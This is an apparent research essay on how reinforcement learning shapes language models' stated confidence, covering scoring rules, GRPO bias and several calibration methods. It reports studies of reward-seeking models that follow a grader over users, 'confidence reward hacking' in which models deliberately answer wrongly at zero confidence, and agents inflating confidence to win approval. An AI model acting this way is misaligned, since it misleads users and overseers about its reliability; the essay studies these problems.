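A result in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) helps to explain why training might leave a model in this state. For any strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule for relabelling its outputs, such as "write 0.6 wherever you would have written 0.8", would lower its expected loss. The model that always writes 0.7 passes this test, since replacing 0.7 with any other number makes the score worse. To gain the remaining 0.04, its reports have to reflect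 information that they currently leave out.

Real models can produce a similar pattern of reports. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) plots the confidences that models state on coding problems after three kinds of training, two of which (RLCR and DCPO) explicitly reward calibration. After all three, the stated confidences cluster at a few values, which correct and incorrect answers share. The plots don't establish that these models had better information internally than they reported, so the similarity to the example is limited to the reports.

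### When the sincere report scores worse

Suppose the model has an internal credence of 0.9 in each of its answers to a set of questions, but only 60% of the answers are right. The table gives the average Brier loss for two possible reports, calculated once with the model's credence and once with the true frequency.

| Report | Loss the model would expect, at 90% | Actual average loss, at 60% |
|---|---|---|
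| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

An ideal reporter would use the middle column and report 0.9, even though she would then score badly. She might well change her mind after seeing her results, and would then have to report a new number to be honest. The training program uses the right-hand column, so it favours 0.6, which isn't what the model believes.

A model could come to write 0.6 in two ways. It could lower its internal estimate to 0.6 and report that, or it could keep the estimate at 0.9 and learn to write 0.6 whenever the estimate is 0.9. Both earn the same reward. The second requires only a relabelling, which can happen late in the network's computation without changing anything earlier. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that a well-trained deep network will usually have already made any simple adjustment of this kind that would help, and that this is one reason modern networks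 are often well calibrated. If they are right, training should be fairly good at removing overconfidence from the model's reports, but that would tell us little about whether it has also removed overconfidence from whatever guides the model's other behaviour.

For a user who only wants to know how often answers like this are right, 0.6 is the better number. But it can mislead a user who also relies on it to predict what the model will do. Suppose the model is an agent that takes some irreversible step whenever its internal estimate exceeds 0.8. A user who reads 0.6 would expect the model not to take the step, but it would.

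### Truthful reports and honest reports

*Truthful AI* (2021) distinguishes honesty, where a system's statements match its beliefs, from truthfulness, where they match the world. It calls a system undeluded if it believes only (or almost only) what is true. A system that is honest and undeluded will also be truthful.

These definitions for plain statements also apply to probabilities. Here b is the model's credence, q is its report, and p is how often it is right in such cases. The report is honest if q = b and truthful as a forecast if q = p. The model is undeluded if b = p. A scoring reward pushes q towards p. In the last example, b was 0.9 and p was 0.6, so the model could be honest or truthful but not both, and the reward favoured the truthful report.

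Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, illustrate the distinction between true and honest reports with a football referee. His linesmen always report offside correctly, but he thinks they have taken bribes, so he ignores them and disallows a valid goal. His call is false but honest. Suppose a video review checks every decision after the match, and he is rewarded for each call it confirms. If he wants the reward and still believes the linesmen were bribed, his best policy is to keep calling what he thinks most likely. So rewarding true answers encourages honesty in someone like him.

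But suppose instead that an automatic procedure adjusts the referee's habits after each match, reinforcing whichever calls the review confirmed. He would end up following the linesmen. By then he might have stopped believing in the bribe, or he might still believe in it but make calls that no longer match his opinion, and the record of his calls would be the same either way.

Friedl and colleagues point out that an objective based only on behaviour can't directly reward a system for saying what it believes. They add that a scoring rule takes the reporter's goals as given and makes honesty serve those goals in one particular situation. The developers of a language model want training to shape the system so that it is also honest later, when a user asks a question and there is no reward.

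Researchers use the word "honest" in several ways, which makes these distinctions easy to miss. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that some treat honesty as an umbrella term that includes calibration. By that definition, a model that RLCR has calibrated is more honest, even if its reports have moved away from its beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) instead separates honesty from accuracy. It treats the answer a model gives consistently elsewhere as the model's belief, and compares what the model states with that belief.

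Liu and Cohan (2026) make the same distinction for confidence in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* Ordinary calibration compares stated confidence with accuracy, while "faithful" calibration compares it with the model's own confidence. They estimated the model's own confidence by sampling more answers to the same question and counting how many contradicted the original. Then they tested whether a phrase like "I think" goes with a stable level of this confidence, whether high or low. Across 13 models, a phrase's average level predicted the model's confidence in new sentences from the same dataset with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16. On other datasets the error was 0.12 to 0.29, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. So even a reader who learned how confident a model is when it says "I think" in one subject couldn't safely assume the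 same level in another. This tests honesty without using accuracy as a stand-in, although it covers words instead of numbers, and agreement between samples is only one candidate for belief.

### Would a perfectly trained model report its belief?

A defender of scoring rewards could accept all of this but reply that the examples involve imperfectly trained models or mistaken beliefs. The model that always wrote 0.7 could still have improved with training, since better reports were available. And a capable model shouldn't often have a credence of 0.9 in cases where it is right 60% of the time.

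The reply has a precise form. Let I stand for all the information that the model could use when it writes its confidence, including the question, its answer, its reasoning and its internal signals. Let p(I) be the share of correct answers among cases with the same I. The expected Brier loss of any report q based on I is then

the average of (q − p(I))² + the average of p(I)(1 − p(I)).

The report affects only the first term, which is zero when q = p(I) in every case. At this optimum, the report uses all the information in I that is relevant to correctness. If the model's belief is also calibrated on I, so that b = p(I), the optimal report equals the belief. This doesn't require the model to aim for a high score or understand the rule.

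The optimal report matches the belief only if the belief is calibrated given all of I. A model could have an internal credence of 0.7 on every question and be right 70% of the time, while other signals in the network separate the questions it gets right 90% of the time from those it gets right 50% of the time. That credence is calibrated in the ordinary sense, but it ignores some of I, so the optimal reports would be 0.9 and 0.5 rather than 0.7.

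This is a strong reply, and for very capable models it may be the main reason to expect honest reports from a scoring reward. Training would naturally draw on an internal signal that already tracks correctness. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) offers some evidence that it does, interpreting its results as a sign that calibration training mostly improves the translation of a signal that the pretrained model already has. However, the reply makes honesty a by-product of accuracy, so where the belief is wrong, the optimal report must differ from it. The argument also applies in full only at the optimum, which training reaches only under demanding conditions.

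**Capacity.** The model must be able to compute p(I) and write it down. Błasiok and colleagues give a simple example of a model that can't. Logistic regression fits a smooth S-shaped curve to the probability of an outcome. Suppose the true probability is 0 at low values of some measurement, 0.5 in the middle and 1 at high values. An S-shaped curve can't follow these steps, and the one with the best logarithmic score is badly calibrated. A constant prediction of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but would score worse. Large neural networks are much more flexible, so this condition is probably the least worrying for them.

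Training has to use enough graded answers that the reports that score best on the training questions also score best on new ones. A model that memorised a small training set could write 1 after every answer the graders marked right and 0 after every other answer. It would get a perfect training score without learning anything about uncertainty. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this is roughly why an earlier generation of image classifiers, which fitted small datasets exactly, were poorly calibrated.

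Training has to find the optimum. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that this kind of reinforcement learning learns only from the confidence values the model happens to sample. If a model almost never writes 0.5, training has little chance to reinforce that value, even when it would earn more. The bunched reports on coding problems suggest that training often stops well short of the optimum.

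**The same distribution.** The cases in use must resemble those in training, because the reward only scores reports on questions that came up in training. The two models described earlier both write 0.9 for famous films and 0.5 for obscure ones. Suppose users start asking who did the lighting on famous films, and both models are right only half the time. The first model's internal estimate may fall to 0.5, and its report with it, giving a Brier loss of 0.25. The second still writes 0.9 because the film is famous, giving a loss of 0.41. Both may have been at the optimum during training, when their reports and rewards were identical.

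Calibration gets worse in practice when the questions change. *Beyond Binary Rewards* used RLCR to train a model on one question-answering dataset. The model's expected calibration error was 0.03 on that dataset and averaged 0.21 on six others. From these figures alone, we can't tell whether the model's internal estimates went wrong on the new questions or its reports stopped following those estimates.

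## How does gradient training move a stated confidence?

An ideal reporter would compare the possible reports and choose the one that scores best. Gradient training can move a model towards that report without the model making this comparison. It can also leave the model far from that report, because a number gets a score only when the model writes it, and the model may rarely write the best-scoring one.

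### The update after one output

Suppose a model has read a question, reasoned about it and written an answer. Call all of this text the context. The model then writes a confidence c, to which it had given the probability π(c | context). In the simplest kind of policy-gradient training, the program moves the parameters a small step in the direction

(R − b) × ∇ log π(c | context).

R is the reward for the output, such as the RLCR reward. The baseline b is a typical reward for the same question. GRPO, the algorithm developers usually use with these rewards, samples a group of outputs for each question and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. It also divides R − b by the spread of rewards in the group. The last factor, the gradient of the log-probability, shows how a small increase in each parameter would change the log-probability of the number the model wrote. The step makes that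 number more likely if R is above the baseline and less likely if R is below it.

The formula contains no derivative of the reward with respect to c. When a model writes 0.9 after a wrong answer, the update lowers the probability of 0.9 but doesn't indicate that 0.6 would have lost less. Training can obtain that information only by scoring outputs that contain 0.6. The same R − b also multiplies the gradient for every other token in the output, so a right answer helps raise the probability of whatever confidence was stated with it, and a wrong answer helps lower it.

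### A better report that rarely comes up

Suppose a model answers 60% of cases correctly in a set that look alike to it. It states a confidence of 0.9 with probability 0.95 and 0.6 with probability 0.05. Stating 0.6 has the lower expected Brier loss (0.24 against 0.33), so an ideal reporter with a credence of 0.6 would switch to 0.6 immediately.

Training can reinforce a stated confidence of 0.6 only if the model writes it. If each output has a 5% chance of giving 0.6, the chance that a group of eight contains one is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. In the other 66% of groups, all eight outputs give 0.9. Training reinforces those with right answers and discourages those with wrong answers, but the differences between their rewards and the group's average add up to zero. If the contexts really are alike, the effects on the probability of writing 0.9 cancel out.

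Even when 0.6 does appear, it may not benefit. These are the RLCR rewards:

| Confidence | Answer right | Answer wrong | Average at 60% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |

Four times in ten, the answer is wrong and the stated confidence of 0.6 earns −0.36. That is usually below the group's average, so the update makes 0.6 less likely, even though it was the better report. Its average reward is higher by 0.09, but that difference emerges only over many outputs.

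The average push on each number is easy to calculate. The network gives each number a logit, a raw value that the software converts into a probability. Averaged over many samples, the push on a number's logit is

(the number's probability) × (its expected reward − the model's average expected reward).

For 0.6, the push is 0.05 × (0.36 − 0.2745), or about 0.004. If the model wrote the two numbers equally often, the push would be 0.0225, about five times as large. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* proves in general that, under the Brier reward, the sizes of the pushes on all the logits add up to at most 2ε when one number has probability 1 − ε.

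This slows the start but doesn't block progress permanently, because the push on 0.6 grows as 0.6 becomes more common. If training took small steps on these two logits alone, nearly half of the updates needed to raise 0.6 from 5% to 50% would only bring it to 10%. Reaching 50% from 1% would take more than four times as many updates as reaching it from 5%. Real training adjusts parameters that many contexts share, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict the length of a training run.

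### Confidence priors in real models

The same study defines a model's confidence prior as the distribution of confidences the model states before reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled ten responses per question from three small open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, on a large set of maths questions. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and even the wrong answers mostly came with one of a few high values.

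Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR reduced its calibration error, but its stated confidences stayed bunched. With RLCR and two similar methods, eight outputs for the same question contained fewer than 5.3 distinct confidence values on average. The RLCR-trained model was also tested on two sets of maths problems, answering 90.8% of questions correctly on MATH-500 and 51.8% on MinervaMath. Accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on MinervaMath, but mean stated confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

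The prior may not be the only cause. In the RLCR run, the training program discarded every group in which all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong. Questions that the model always fails, where its stated confidence should be lowest, therefore contributed nothing to training.

The study also slightly overstates its result when it concludes that the trained models only move probability among a few dominant values and do not learn to separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC did fall during training, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68 across the three methods. But RLCR raised the average AUROC on eight maths benchmarks from 0.72 to 0.82, so the model did learn something about which of its answers were right.

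### Teaching the missing numbers first

The proposed fix, CalibSFT, adds a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to reproduce example texts. To make these examples, the researchers sampled 50 responses to each training question and replaced the confidence stated in each response with a target. For a right answer, the target is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 1. For a wrong answer, it is halfway between the success rate and 0. If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, its right answers get a target of 0.8 and its wrong answers 0.3, so the average target across all its responses is still 0.6.

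The researchers drew the same number of examples for each of 100 target values because 61% of the targets would otherwise have been exactly 0 or 1. The model learned to reproduce the confidence in every example, but the reasoning and answer only in examples where the answer was right.

In this stage, the push on the target's logit is 1 minus the target's current probability. Rarer targets therefore get stronger pushes, so this stage can introduce rare numbers quickly. If the target is 0.6 and the model gives it a probability of 0.05, the push is 0.95, more than 200 times the average push from the reward in the example above.

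The results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight maths benchmarks and eight of general reasoning, were as follows:

| Training | Maths ECE | Maths AUROC | General ECE | General AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Supervised stage only | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR only | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Supervised stage, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

Average calibration and AUROC also improved for the other four reinforcement learning methods, and average accuracy did not fall. The RLCR runs with and without the supervised stage both discarded groups whose answers were all right or all wrong, so that filter can't explain the improvement. On general reasoning, though, the supervised stage alone made the model worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

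Results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fit the idea that reinforcement learning works better when it has more confidence values to choose from. The original model was 94% accurate, with an ECE of 0.03. The supervised stage left accuracy about the same but raised the ECE to 0.31. At that accuracy, an error that large must be mostly underconfidence, probably caused by the even spread of training targets. RLCR then brought the ECE back down to 0.03. But the supervised stage also teaches calibration directly, so the wider choice of values may account for only part of its benefit.

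The targets come from counting right answers, so like the reward they don't depend on what the model believes.

### Scoring every number at once

*ConfTuner* avoids sampling the confidence altogether. After the model has answered, the training program reads off the probability qᵢ that the model gives to each percentage i from 0 to 100. It then averages the Brier losses that all these numbers would have earned:

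loss = Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program follows the gradient of this loss directly.

In the example, 0.6 now affects every update, whether or not the model would have written it. The method also compares all the numbers on the same answer, whereas GRPO may compare a 0.6 that followed a wrong answer with a 0.9 that followed a right one. Updates therefore no longer depend on which number the model happened to write, and they are much less noisy. Some noise remains because each answer is still either right or wrong.

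However, the average push on 0.6 is the same as before, about 0.004. Sampling estimates the gradient of an average loss, while this method calculates that gradient exactly, so each number's push is still multiplied by its probability. An unlikely number gets a small push every time instead of a larger one occasionally.

The researchers trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions. For Llama, 2,000 training questions were enough for good results. On HotpotQA questions not used in training, the ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen. One reason for Qwen's weaker result could be that training has little effect on confidence numbers the model is unlikely to state, though the training settings also differed between the models.

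### Does the model come to seek the score?

All of these updates can happen even if the model has no information that a score exists. AI safety researchers disagree about how often such training still produces a model that pursues reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* is a call for proofs or experiments that would help settle the question.

One argument is that reward shapes a policy but doesn't automatically become its goal. In policy-gradient methods, the reward only sets the direction and size of an update, which strengthens whatever led to the well-rewarded output. Training could therefore lead a model to choose numbers for the sake of the score only if reasoning about the score already influenced its numbers. A process that selects for high reward need not produce a model whose goal is high reward, because the process selects just as strongly for anything else that reliably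 goes with high reward in training, such as a habit of writing 0.6 after a certain kind of question.

Language models have read a great deal about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning starts, so they may well already have thoughts about the score that training can strengthen. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found evidence that something like this happens. They took checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each checkpoint further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user or the developer, preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If a model follows the grader, the two copies should use opposite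 coding styles.

The difference in the grader's favour tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the differences stayed fairly flat and near zero. In a test where a model could finish its task only by breaking a promise, the late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more than the early one's on what the model believed the grader rewarded.

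These experiments didn't involve stated confidence, but they matter for the guarantee. A model that seeks reward and believes its confidence will be graded with a Brier score is close to an ideal reporter, so it has a reason to report its credence. If the same model believes the grader rewards confident answers, it has a reason to overstate its confidence. Its honesty depends on what it believes about the grader, and those beliefs may change once training ends. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to very different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it.

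Evidence of reward-seeking wouldn't establish that the model has a credence either. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a reward-seeking motivation as a pattern that favours actions it "believes" will lead to high reward. But Redwood offers this description as a way to predict a model's outputs and doesn't claim that the network contains a belief-like mechanism.

### Reading a signal or relying on cues

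If a model doesn't reason about the score, its stated confidence could come from an internal signal that tracks whether the answer is right (introspective readout) or from cues such as the topic, the length of the question or how often "maybe" appears in its reasoning. A single update can strengthen the influence of both, because the gradient is computed for every parameter that affected the stated confidence.

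A toy example shows how training can divide credit between an internal signal and a surface cue. The internal signal s is +1 when a question is easy for the network and −1 when it is hard. The cue l is +2 for short questions and −2 for long ones. The network states a confidence of 0.9 when w₁s + w₂l is positive and 0.5 when it is negative. In training, every easy question is short and every hard one is long. Both weights start at zero, and each update changes a weight in proportion to its input.

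The weight w₂ then grows twice as fast as w₁. Since the cue's values are also twice as large, the cue ends up contributing four times as much as the signal. During training, this model writes the same numbers as one that uses only the signal. But if a user pads an easy question with several paragraphs of background, the cue becomes −2 and outweighs the signal. The model then writes 0.5, even though its internal signal is still +1, which marks the question as easy.

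The signal and the cues predict right answers equally well as long as they rise and fall together in the training data. They stop moving together when something changes the cues but not the chance of a right answer. For example, a developer might later train the model to reason more tersely. If the model had learned to state lower confidence when its reasoning contained hedging words, its stated confidence would rise as those words disappeared, even if its answers were no better.

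*ConfTuner* provides some evidence about which solution models learn. When the researchers asked the trained Llama model to state its confidence before answering, AUROC fell only from 0.74 to 0.73 on HotpotQA, but from 0.70 to 0.62 on GSM8K. So on HotpotQA, the model could predict whether its answer would be correct almost as well from the question alone. It may have relied on the topic or the wording, or the network may already represent whether it has stored the relevant facts before it writes an answer.

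Training on one dataset and testing on another gave mixed evidence about whether the model learns to use a general signal. The untrained Llama model had an AUROC of 0.50 on GSM8K, no better than chance. Training on HotpotQA raised this to 0.70, about as high as training on GSM8K itself, as we'd expect if both kinds of training had taught the model to use the same general signal. But training on GSM8K lowered AUROC on HotpotQA from 0.69 to 0.66. Learning only to use a general signal shouldn't have made the model worse at ranking its HotpotQA answers, so the model trained on maths probably relied at least partly on features specific to maths problems.

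## When does training favour a number other than the true probability?

In the earlier example of a model that rarely wrote 0.6, the average update favoured 0.6, so training was slow but went in the right direction. Training can favour the wrong number if the algorithm rescales rewards in a way that changes which report is best, or if the model can get a higher reward by deliberately making its own answer worse. The same can happen if rewards for accuracy and calibration interfere with each other, or if the report affects things besides the score.

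### Dividing by the spread

After subtracting the group's average reward, GRPO divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Even with a proper scoring rule, this division can make training favour a number other than the true probability when every output in the group is scored against the same outcome, as happens when a model forecasts an event.

Suppose the event has probability p and the reward is the negative Brier score. The reports in a group lie close to some value q, with a small standard deviation s. Take a report that is d above the group's average:

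- If the event happens, the higher report earns about 2(1 − q)d more than the average reward. The rewards have a standard deviation of about 2(1 − q)s, so dividing leaves d/s.
- If the event doesn't happen, the higher report earns about 2qd less than the average reward. The standard deviation is about 2qs, so dividing leaves −d/s.

Averaged over both outcomes, the push towards the higher report is

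2(p − q)d without the division, and (2p − 1)d/s with it.

Dividing each training update to the reported probability q by the update's size keeps only its direction, which gives reports the same incentive as absolute error. The average push is then upward whenever the true probability p is above 0.5 and downward whenever p is below 0.5, regardless of q, so reports drift towards 1 or 0. Without the division, the average push disappears when q reaches p, so reports settle at the true probability.

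The group below has three reports on an event with a 70% chance. The figures show how far each report's reward is above or below the group's average.

| Report | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average at 70% | Average at 70%, after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | −0.031 | +0.069 | −0.001 | −0.52 |
| 0.70 | +0.002 | +0.002 | +0.002 | +0.06 |
| 0.75 | +0.029 | −0.071 | −0.001 | +0.46 |

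Without the division, training reinforces only the correct report of 0.70. With it, training mostly reinforces 0.75.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derive an approximate formula that also covers wider spreads. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the group's rewards if the event happens, and σ₀ the standard deviation if it doesn't. In the formula, GRPO multiplies the "happens" part of the average push by 1/σ₁ and the "doesn't happen" part by 1/σ₀. The small-spread values above again give (2p − 1)d/s. If the model spreads its reports evenly between 0 and 1, σ₁ and σ₀ are equal, so the division introduces no bias. As the reports gather above 0.5, σ₀ becomes larger than σ₁, which shrinks the penalty for overconfidence and pushes the reports even higher.

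They tested this first on artificial data, with 10,000 questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own true probability of a "yes", and a very simple model, rewarded with the logarithmic score, learned to report a probability for each. With ordinary GRPO, the model ended up reporting 0.01 for every category below 0.5 and 0.99 for every category above it. Its ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when they removed the division.

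Bereket and Leskovec also trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict whether turning down a particular gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity in cells. The ECE on new genes was 0.292 when GRPO divided by the standard deviation and 0.036 when it didn't. Accuracy hardly changed (67% and 68%), because predictions of 0.99 and 0.7 both count as "yes", so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Two other algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation, PPO and RLOO, also produced well-calibrated models. The comparison puts GRPO at a slight disadvantage, because its validation score started falling early in training and Bereket and Leskovec deliberately evaluated a late version to see how the trend would continue.

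They trained only with the logarithmic score, but they also calculated the pushes for the Brier score and found the same pattern. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later trained with both rules in *ALPHABET*. Their model, based on GLM-4.5-Air, searches dated news articles and forecasts events listed on a prediction market. Under both rules, the division made the probabilities steadily worse but left the accuracy of the model's top choice about the same. Most of the damage was to calibration, and the forecasts became too extreme.

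Ye and colleagues also extend the theory to events with more than two possible outcomes. In large groups, they show, each update acts as if the probability of outcome k were proportional to

(its true probability) / (σₖ + ε),

where σₖ is the standard deviation of the rewards when k happens and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. So the scoring rule still works, but it elicits a distorted probability. In the two-outcome Brier case with a small spread, the odds of this distorted target are the true odds multiplied by the odds the model currently reports. If the truth is 0.7 and the model reports 0.7, the target is about 0.84. Once the model reports 0.84, the target is about 0.93. With more outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecast or move probability from one outcome to another.

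Developers can fix this by leaving out the division. They can still subtract the group's average, because in a group of G outputs this multiplies the expected push by (G − 1)/G, which changes its size but not its direction.

In question answering, the distortion should usually be weaker. Each output contains its own answer, so a group often has both right and wrong answers, and GRPO divides all of their rewards by the same number. The problem returns when a group's answers are all right or all wrong, because the rewards then differ only due to the stated confidences. The RLCR run described earlier discarded such groups, which would have limited the distortion.

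### When a wrong answer pays better

A model that answers questions chooses both the answer and its stated confidence in that answer. Under a Brier reward alone, it can therefore score perfectly by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. RLCR's bonus of 1 for a correct answer removes this incentive, but the same bonus doesn't remove it under the logarithmic score.

With the bonus and the logarithmic score, even a calibrated report of 0.5 earns only 0.5 + ln 0.5 on average, or about −0.19, while giving up earns 0. These are the average rewards for a calibrated report on an answer with probability p of being correct:

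| Reward | Average when calibrated | Giving up pays better when |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus + Brier (RLCR) | p² | never |
| Bonus + twice the Brier penalty | 2p² − p | p is below 0.5 |
| Bonus + logarithmic score | p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | p is below about 0.65 |

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* calls this problem "confidence reward hacking" and works out which rewards avoid it. Let f(q) be the reward for a correct answer with stated confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. The result extends the RLCR theorem by letting the bonus for correctness vary with the confidence. It requires that:

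- f′(q)/(q − 1) and g′(q)/q are equal at every q, and their common value h(q) is negative
- as q approaches 0, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one

We can see why in two steps. If the answer is correct with probability p, then raising q changes the expected reward at the rate

p f′(q) + (1 − p) g′(q) = h(q)(q − p).

Because h(q) is negative, the expected reward rises until q reaches p and then falls, so the calibrated report is best. A calibrated model's expected reward changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p), so better answers receive more reward as long as a correct answer receives more than a wrong one at the same confidence. This difference increases with confidence, so it only needs to be checked near 0. There, RLCR gives about 0 to right and wrong answers alike. The doubled Brier penalty gives about −1 to a right answer and about 0 to a wrong one. With the logarithmic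 score, the reward for a right answer falls without limit as confidence approaches 0.

The researchers tested these predictions by training Qwen 2.5 3B on several datasets, leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. One dataset was a version of HotpotQA from which they had removed two source documents per question at random, so that some questions lacked the evidence needed to answer them. The percentages of correct answers after training were:

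| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Bonus + Brier (RLCR) | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Bonus + twice the Brier penalty | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Bonus + logarithmic score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Brier only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

As predicted, the exploitable rewards reduced accuracy, and proportionally more on harder questions. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Such a report is perfectly calibrated and may even be honest, but the user doesn't learn how likely the model's best attempt would have been to succeed.

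The theory predicts the incentive better than it predicts what a particular training run will do. On the original HotpotQA, accuracy was about 65% with either of the exploitable bonus rewards, close to the 66% from rewarding correctness alone. On DeepMath, a set of harder maths problems, accuracy fell to almost 0 with both of these rewards, even on the easy problems. Training on correctness alone gave 53% accuracy on the easy problems, so the model could presumably have solved some of them often enough for an honest attempt to earn more reward than giving up. Perhaps giving up spread to these problems because the same parameters handle every question.

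Trainers can use the logarithmic score if they make it small enough compared with the bonus. Dividing it by ln 202 satisfies the conditions for every confidence above 1/203, or about 0.5%, and this version preserved accuracy in the experiments. Trainers can also clip the reported confidence so that it never falls below that level. But clipping can introduce a small error because, as Ye and colleagues point out, a logarithmic reward that treats every probability below 0.001 as if it were 0.001 is no longer proper. For example, if the true probability of an event is 0.0005, reporting 0 scores slightly better than reporting 0.0005.

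Even among rewards that can't be exploited, the choice of reward affects which errors remain when training stops short of the optimum. Under the Brier score, overstating and understating a probability by the same amount reduce the expected reward equally. Suppose instead that a model reporting probability q receives q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Reporting the true probability still maximises the expected reward, but overstating it can be penalised more than understating it. If the true probability is 0.5, reporting 0.7 reduces the expected reward by about 0.055, while reporting 0.3 reduces it by about 0.032. In the experiments, rewards that penalised overconfidence more heavily tended to produce less overconfident models, as expected. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many badly formatted answers made the results hard to interpret.

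### Training the answer and the confidence together

A single reward for both accuracy and calibration can also make each harder to learn. RLCR gives every token in an output the same reward, so the reasoning behind a correct answer receives less reward when the model states low confidence, even if the reasoning was equally good.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, prove that the gradients for accuracy and calibration point in partly opposite directions when a model is overconfident and tends to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Training for accuracy makes the right answers more common, which raises the model's average confidence, but calibration training needs to lower that average.

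However, their calculation of the calibration gradient holds the model's accuracy fixed. Suppose the model's average confidence is 0.95 on right answers and 0.85 on wrong ones. If training turns one in ten of its outputs from wrong to right, accuracy rises by 0.10 but average confidence rises by only 0.01, so the model becomes less overconfident. The proof therefore shows that accuracy training raises confidence, but not that it makes calibration worse.

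Their remedy, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The reward for correctness applies only to the tokens before the marker, and the reward for confidence applies only to the tokens after it. The separation isn't complete, because the same network parameters produce both parts.

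The main experiments trained Qwen3-8B on maths and tested it on five sets of competition and other maths problems. These are the averages when the models had to state their confidence:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO, rewarding correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO without separate updates | 57.3% | 0.258 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

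Separating the updates clearly improved both accuracy and calibration in DCPO. The evidence that RLCR reduces accuracy is weaker. On average, it was only 0.9 percentage points less accurate than GRPO, although the gap was 7.2 points on one small set of competition problems. In the experiments with Qwen 2.5 3B, adding the Brier score to the bonus usually reduced accuracy little or not at all. A conflict between accuracy and calibration may slow some training runs, but large losses of accuracy seem avoidable.

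*On the effectiveness of reward functions* notes that DCPO's confidence reward also isn't a proper scoring rule. The reward is the negative absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target, which is a weighted average of the model's success rate on that question and the result of the particular answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong). With equal weights, this is the same target as in CalibSFT, so a success rate of 60% again gives 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. If the model can't tell which of its answers are right, the reward favours stating 0.8, which gives an average error of 0.20, over stating the true 0.6, which gives 0.24.

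Ma and colleagues prove that training the answer and the confidence separately leads to the right average confidence under a strictly proper scoring rule, but the proof doesn't cover the reward they used. Their method, DCPO, also keeps GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Its results support separate updates, which developers could combine with a proper reward and no division.

### When the report decides what happens next

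Reporting high confidence often has benefits apart from the score. For example, a company might let an AI agent carry out a plan only if the agent reports a high enough chance of success. If the agent benefits from approval, it has a stake in what it reports, and such stakes distort human forecasts.

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, analyse this situation. The agent believes that its plan will succeed with probability p and reports q. With the Brier score, its payoff is

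γ × (the chance of approval at q) − β(q − p)²,

where γ is the value it places on approval and β the weight it places on accuracy. Suppose that approval becomes more likely as the report rises past p. Going slightly above p then costs almost nothing in score, because the Brier score is flat at its optimum, but it brings a real gain in the chance of approval. The honest report therefore can't be the best one. The same argument works for other smooth strictly proper scores, and when γ is small, the exaggeration grows in proportion to it.

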